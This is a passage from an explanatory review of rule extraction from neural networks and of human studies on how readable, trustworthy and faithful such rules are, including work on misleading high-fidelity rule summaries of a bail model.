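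Alsowail, Ho and Mackie presented another black-box conversion in *From MLPs to Logic* (July 2026), followed by a search for unnecessary rules. The initial tree had 14 rules for breast cancer and 31 for diabetes. They removed rules one, two or three at a time and measured the accuracy after each removal. Using these results and two other measures of each rule's importance, they reduced the lists to four and eight rules. Accuracy on breast cancer rose from 89% to 92%, compared with 94% for the network.

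Alsowail and colleagues call a rule redundant if removing it hardly changes the accuracy, even if it changes some outputs. Accuracy rose by three percentage points, so some predictions must have changed. The shorter list may be the better diagnostic tool, but higher accuracy doesn't make it a more faithful description of the network.

### Which layers have simple rules

DeepRED assumes that reasonably simple rules can describe each layer. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested this by measuring how accurate a rule for a single neuron can be at different levels of complexity. For each neuron, the search works as follows:

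1. Choose the threshold on the neuron's activation that says most about the network's final output. The rule has to predict whether the neuron is above it.
2. For each incoming neuron, choose the threshold that says most about this condition. Reverse the comparison if the connecting weight is negative.
3. Sort the incoming neurons by the size of their weights.
4. Try every M-of-N rule over the first N neurons on this list, for every N, and keep the one with the lowest value of error + β × complexity.

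A larger β favors simpler rules. Complexity is the logarithm of the number of conditions in the expanded rule, M × C(N, M), divided by the largest value possible for that layer. C(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M conditions out of N. For example, "2 of 3" expands into three pairs, which contain six conditions.

One neuron in the first layer of a clothing classifier illustrates the trade-off. A "5 of 13" rule had an error of 2.5%, a "3 of 4" rule had 4.3%, and a single condition had 13%. (The paper prints these errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but its accuracy figures imply that they are fractions.)

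The main experiments used image networks with two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and a final layer with one unit per digit. In the networks trained from start to finish, only the final layer had rules that were simple and accurate. With ReLUs, these rules had an average complexity of 0.087 and an error of 1.3%. The 128-unit layer was the hardest to describe. The researchers attribute this to its many inputs, which matter little individually but have a large combined effect. A similar network with tanh units had simpler rules at about the same error, perhaps because tanh levels off at both ends.

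A third network was an exception to this pattern. Its first three layers learned to compress images before its final layer learned to classify them. Its 128-unit layer was easier to describe than those of the other two networks, but its final layer had no accurate rules at any complexity. The abstract's description of the final layers of such networks as highly explainable is therefore too broad.

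Two details make the good results for final layers less impressive. Each final unit stands for one of ten digits, so a rule that always outputs "no" would be right about 90% of the time. A complexity of 0.087 is also low only for M-of-N rules. In a layer with 128 inputs, a "5 of 11" rule has about this complexity but expands into 462 ordinary rules.

The rules for the final layer also refer to the 128 hidden units, not to pixels. Rewriting them in terms of the image would require describing those units, and the search did worst on that layer. Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way of explaining a network's internal logic, although they acknowledge that a more thorough search might find better rules.

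Later work only weakly supports this conclusion. Contreras and colleagues report that in layers closer to the output, fewer units distinguish between the classes. In their breast cancer example, however, the share of such units is about the same in the first hidden layer (three of ten) and the second (one of three). They also examined the retrained copy of the network, not the original.

ECLAIRE's results don't settle the question either. The method describes only the combinations of activations that help predict the class, so it can work even if most individual neurons have no simple rules. DeepRED converted an eight-input network exactly, which shows that hidden layers can have exact rules, but that network was built by hand for that purpose.

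### Why checking the rules is hard

Wurm's result that checking extracted rules is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks holds even for a single threshold rule.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The construction uses the function f from the one-input example at the start, which is 0 below 0, equals its input between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 above that:

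1. Give each variable an input x between 0 and 1. Compute f(2x − 1) for "true" and f(1 − 2x) for "false". At x = 0.8, these are 0.6 and 0. They can never both be above zero.
2. For each clause, add up the values of its three parts and apply f.
3. Add up the results for all q clauses, subtract q − 1, and apply a ReLU.

The output reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1. Each clause then has at least one part above zero, and making all those parts true solves the puzzle. Conversely, any solution gives an output of 1. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1" is therefore correct exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A method that could check every such rule quickly could also solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

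Showing that a rule is wrong is easier with a counterexample in hand. The proof only needs to list which ReLUs are on and which of the rule's comparisons hold for that input. The remaining constraints are linear, so a linear program can quickly confirm that such an input exists. There may be no comparably short proof that a correct rule is correct.

This concerns the hardest cases, so it does not rule out checking extracted rules in practice. A mixed-integer program like those for finding stable neurons can search the region a rule covers for an input where the network's prediction differs from the rule's. For small networks, this could show which DeepRED or ECLAIRE rules always hold and which only fit the sampled data. For large networks, the search may take too long, even with simple threshold conditions.

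Wurm proves that if a ReLU network's score is not constant, no finite set of correct rules that only give ranges for the output can determine the score everywhere. There is always a small box of inputs in which the same rules apply throughout, and another network can rearrange the scores within this box and still satisfy every rule. The earlier rewritings of one-input networks avoid this limit because their rules contain formulas, such as "output x".

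Wurm leaves open whether there is a direct, efficient way to turn weighted conditions into conditions on single features, perhaps with extra network layers. Because checking either kind of rule is co-NP-complete, a translation through 3SAT exists in principle, but the resulting network would look nothing like the original.

A change of variables can turn a weighted test into a threshold on one input, but it can complicate other tests. Suppose a network uses the condition 2x1 + 3x2 > 6, and we define u1 = 2x1 + 3x2 and u2 = x2. An extra layer can recover x1 as (u1 − 3u2)/2 and pass both original features to the network. The condition becomes u1 > 6, but the simple condition x1 > 1 becomes the weighted test u1 − 3u2 > 2. With two features, one change of variables can simplify weighted tests in at most two different directions, while a network may have hundreds. A person reading "u1 > 6" would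 also need to know how to calculate u1.

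## How many rules people can follow

Experiments with human readers only partly support using rule counts to measure readability. With some practice, people use a list of ten rules about as accurately as a list of two if they can look at it. From memory, they make many mistakes even with a tree of at most eight leaves. They also sometimes find a longer rule more convincing than a shorter one.

### One model with and without its redundant tests

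Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, came closest to testing directly whether removing redundant conditions helps. Their participants guarded a simulated military checkpoint and had to classify approaching vehicles as civilian or hostile. The short version of the model is a tree with three tests and four paths:

- If the vehicle has several occupants, it is civilian.
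- If the driver is alone and does not slow down, it is hostile.
- If the driver is alone and slows down, but there are other signs of a threat, it is hostile.
- If the driver is alone and slows down, and there are no other signs of a threat, it is civilian.

The full version includes all three questions on every path, so it has seven tests and eight leaves. Written as rules, it has 24 conditions instead of nine, and all 15 extra conditions are redundant. The third version is a table that lists a risk for each of the eight combinations, with the instruction to shoot if the risk is above 50%. All three versions classify every vehicle the same way.

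Each of the 186 participants studied one version for three minutes, then practiced on videos until they had classified every combination correctly five times in a row. This required at least 40 trials. Later, without advance warning, they had to reproduce the model from memory.

| | Short tree | Full tree | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice trials (median) | 47.0 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Seconds spent reading feedback (median) | 136 | 198 | 227 |
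| Errors during practice (mean) | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Recall score (mean) | 98.0% | 91.0% | 82.3% |
| Participants with perfect recall | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

The short tree did best on every measure. The abstract describes all the effects as large, but in the paper's own tests the effects on practice trials and errors were small or small to medium. Recall was low for the table, perhaps partly because it includes risk figures, which the trees don't have.

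Even the short tree has two redundant conditions when its paths are written as separate rules. The third rule doesn't need "slows down", because the second rule already covers lone drivers who don't slow down. The fourth doesn't need "the driver is alone", because the first rule already covers drivers who aren't alone. Deleting both conditions would leave seven, but the rules would overlap and no longer form a tree. Keller and colleagues did not test that version, so their result supports removing unnecessary tests from a tree, but not necessarily shortening its rules until they overlap.

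### Reading rules and remembering them

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people online, after excluding another 300 who failed a comprehension check. Small neural networks used six features to predict either the quality of a wine or whether a mushroom was poisonous. Some participants got a decision tree of depth two or three that approximated the network. Others got a weight for each feature, and had to multiply each weight by the feature's value and add up the results. A third group got a mix of both. Participants predicted the network's answer in 40 trials, with the explanation in view in only some of them.

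The tree agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown, so anyone who applied it perfectly would have scored about 90%. With the tree in view, participants scored 78.7% on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine. From memory, they scored 63.9% on both, compared with 50% for guessing. People who had learned the weights did about equally well from memory and with the weights in view.

Interviews with 24 students suggest why. Many who used the weights remembered only which features pushed the score up or down, and that was often enough. Using a tree from memory required recalling each feature, its threshold and the order of the tests. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72.

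Neither the tree nor the weights were better overall. On mushrooms, readers scored 78.7% with the tree in view and 65.6% with the weights in view. On wine, readers working from memory scored 72.3% with the weights and 63.9% with the tree. Tree depth had no significant effect, but the experiment only compared trees with at most four leaves and trees with at most eight.

### What slows readers down

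In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues measured how different kinds of complexity affect reading time. They hand-wrote rule lists about imaginary aliens' food preferences or medical treatment, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check a given one, or decide whether changing one fact would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people and analyzed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take long breaks.

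| Change to the rule list | Range tested | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra seconds, food |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 2 to 10 rules | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2 to 5 terms | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 concepts | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more appearance of the same conditions | 2 to 5 appearances | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts, which are combinations of conditions that the rules use repeatedly, slowed readers the most. This effect was significant in both the food and medicine settings. Repeating conditions in several rules had no significant effect. The paper's text reports a significant effect for the number of rules and terms only in the food setting, but the p-values in its table show one only in the medicine setting.

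None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because participants were told to put accuracy ahead of speed. Participants rated lists with more rules, longer conclusions or more concepts as harder to use. Lage and colleagues did not measure confidence.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues had people answer questions about credit-scoring models in different forms. According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), by Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, larger models did make people's answers less accurate, as well as slower and less confident, though the link was weaker in parts of the study. Lage and colleagues report that people in the experiment preferred decision tables and answered more accurately with them than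 with the other forms. Keller's participants did worst with a table, but they had to memorize it.

Surprisingly, Lage's readers were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was written out inside the rules than when it had a name and a separate definition. Fürnkranz and colleagues expect named concepts to help when they shorten a list substantially. Their example is the odd-or-even problem that DeepRED's eight-input network solved. With r inputs, a plain list needs 2^(r−1) rules, but a list that uses named intermediate results needs only 2(r − 1). For that network, this would be 14 rules instead of 128. Lage's lists had only four rules plus the definitions, so naming concepts could not have shortened them much.

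### When longer rules seem more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues studied whether people believe rules, which is different from whether they can follow them. Across five experiments, they showed 390 people pairs of rules that made the same prediction and covered about equally many examples but differed in length, and asked which rule was more plausible. The participants gave almost 3,000 judgments.

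In the first experiment, people tended to prefer the longer rule for mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and plausibility) and for quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no significant difference in the other two domains, traffic accidents and movie ratings.

Part of this preference comes from misreading "and". In everyday language, "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, not just the people in both. Someone who reads a rule this way may think that an extra condition makes it apply to more cases. When the researchers added test questions to screen out this misunderstanding, the preference disappeared for cities (−0.03) but only fell to 0.28 for mushrooms.

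Participants also found rules about mushrooms and cities more plausible when the rule's most relevant condition had a higher relevance rating from other participants. A long rule has more chances to include a highly relevant condition. For mushrooms, the average relevance of a rule's features had a slightly negative effect on plausibility, so one highly relevant condition seems to matter more than several moderately relevant ones.

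Prior knowledge may also matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand for data about labor agreements, a familiar topic, but smaller models easier to understand for data about contact lenses. They also report that medical experts in a 1993 study rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

### Redundant conditions as clutter and as context

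The two types of redundant condition probably affect readers differently. In the loan example, one rule required an income above 40,000 and also above 80,000. The lower bound is locally redundant and adds no information. Removing it should slightly reduce the reader's effort, but no study seems to have tested this directly. Keller's model has only yes-or-no features, and Lage's repeated conditions were spread over different rules.

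The globally redundant condition in the same rule, a debt of at least 10,000, still shows which applicants need the higher income. Removing it makes the rule easier to apply, but readers can no longer see from this rule alone why the tree has a second income threshold.

One solution is to keep the short rule and list the context separately. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a similar method by Gamberger and Lavrač that adds "supporting factors", features that differ strongly between the classes but that the rule doesn't need. Medical experts found rules more plausible with these factors. Listing them separately lets readers see which conditions decide the outcome and which only describe typical cases.

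When a model adds up the outputs of several rules, thresholds that look repetitive may all be needed. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) notes that such models often contain rules with different thresholds on the same features, so their effects add up without a single clear boundary. Rules with opposite effects can also apply to the same input. The paper argues that tracing a prediction through such rules takes considerable mental effort, but it did not test this with readers. If each rule tests only one feature, merging the thresholds, as is done for boosted stumps, would do some of this work in advance.

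### Short rules that mislead

A rule set can be easy to follow and still mislead readers about the model. In the second part of Rawshan's experiment, participants had to change one feature to flip the network's answer. On the wine data, people who had learned the tree succeeded in only 26.8% of trials, even though the tree gave the same answer as the network on 90% of the cases shown. People who had learned the weights succeeded in 43.6% of trials.

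Some of these failures were probably the participants' mistakes, such as repeating a change that had worked for a different wine. But participants also tended to make small changes, probably aiming just past the tree's thresholds, and the network's class changes at different values. If the rules had matched the network's class everywhere, any change that led to a leaf with the other class would have worked.

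Average fidelity can also hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose a rule list agrees with a bank's model on 98% of 10,000 applicants. If the 200 disagreements all fall within a group of 400 people, the list contradicts the model for half of that group.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately misled readers with rule summaries of a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and wrote three summaries of it with fidelities between 97% and 99%. Each of 41 law students saw either the model or one of the summaries, and decided whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

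| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender and criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary without race, gender or the preferred features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with criminal history but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The preferred features were earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which students had named as the most relevant in a survey. Each group had only about ten people, but the differences were very large. The students' explanations also show that their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the summaries, despite a warning that the summaries showed only correlations.

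Even a rule with perfect fidelity to the model can rely on a feature the model doesn't use. Lakkaraju and Bastani give the example of two features, x1 and x2, that are always equal in the data. If the model outputs "yes" when x2 is at least 0, the rule "if x1 is at least 0, then yes" matches it on all of the data, although the model never uses x1.

The same problem can arise when a program removes redundant conditions. If x1 always equals x2 in the input domain, the program can delete either condition from a rule that requires both to be at least 0 without changing any output. If x2 is a feature that readers would object to, such as race, deleting its condition hides the model's use of it. The order in which a program deletes conditions can therefore affect whether people trust the model, even when every version of the rules matches the model exactly.

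### Training a readable model instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that we should avoid this problem by training models that people can understand. Rudin warns that explaining black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause serious harm in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. The bail experiment supports this argument because its model was a readable list of rules, and almost everyone who saw the list rejected it.

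The argument is strongest when someone is choosing a new model. A short rule list that matches a network on every input can replace the network, but people who rely on a list that doesn't match will sometimes be wrong about the network's decisions. A separately trained rule list that is accurate enough avoids both the conversion and the mismatch.

However, a model can be transparent and still too long to read. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with a formula for predicting loan defaults that multiplies powers of 42 features. They reduced it to about seven features, and then to three simpler forms:

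- a directional rule, which says only whether each feature should be high or low, but still uses the exact values to rank loans
- a scorecard, which gives points for each feature on the risky side of a threshold
- a tally, which counts those features and predicts a default when, for example, at least six of seven are on the risky side

The tally is an M-of-N rule. The next table shows how closely each form's ranking of loans matches the original's (1 is the same order and 0 is no relation) and how well each form detects defaults (chance gives about 0.10).

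| Form | Agreement with the original ranking | Detection of defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 42 features | 1.00 | 0.886 |
| Shortened formula | 0.85 | 0.885 |
| Directional rule | 0.57 | 0.642 |
| Scorecard | 0.21 | 0.329 |
| Tally | 0.20 | 0.300 |

The 36 people surveyed found all three simpler forms easier to understand than the shortened formula, but they did not know how well each form predicted defaults. Among those with a clear professional background, AI researchers chose the scorecard or tally in 72% of cases, while people in finance chose the directional rule in 57%. The scorecard and tally were the least faithful to the original. The thresholds were each feature's median, and better-chosen ones might have kept the simpler forms closer to the original.

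Readable types of model can also contain redundancy of their own, as in the trees that Siala and colleagues tested.

Training a new model also doesn't help people who need to understand an existing one. A regulator investigating why a bank's network rejected certain applicants needs to know what that network does, and a more readable model with different errors can't show this. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people explore an existing model through several sets of rules, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Of six other law students who could explore the bail model this way, only one trusted it.
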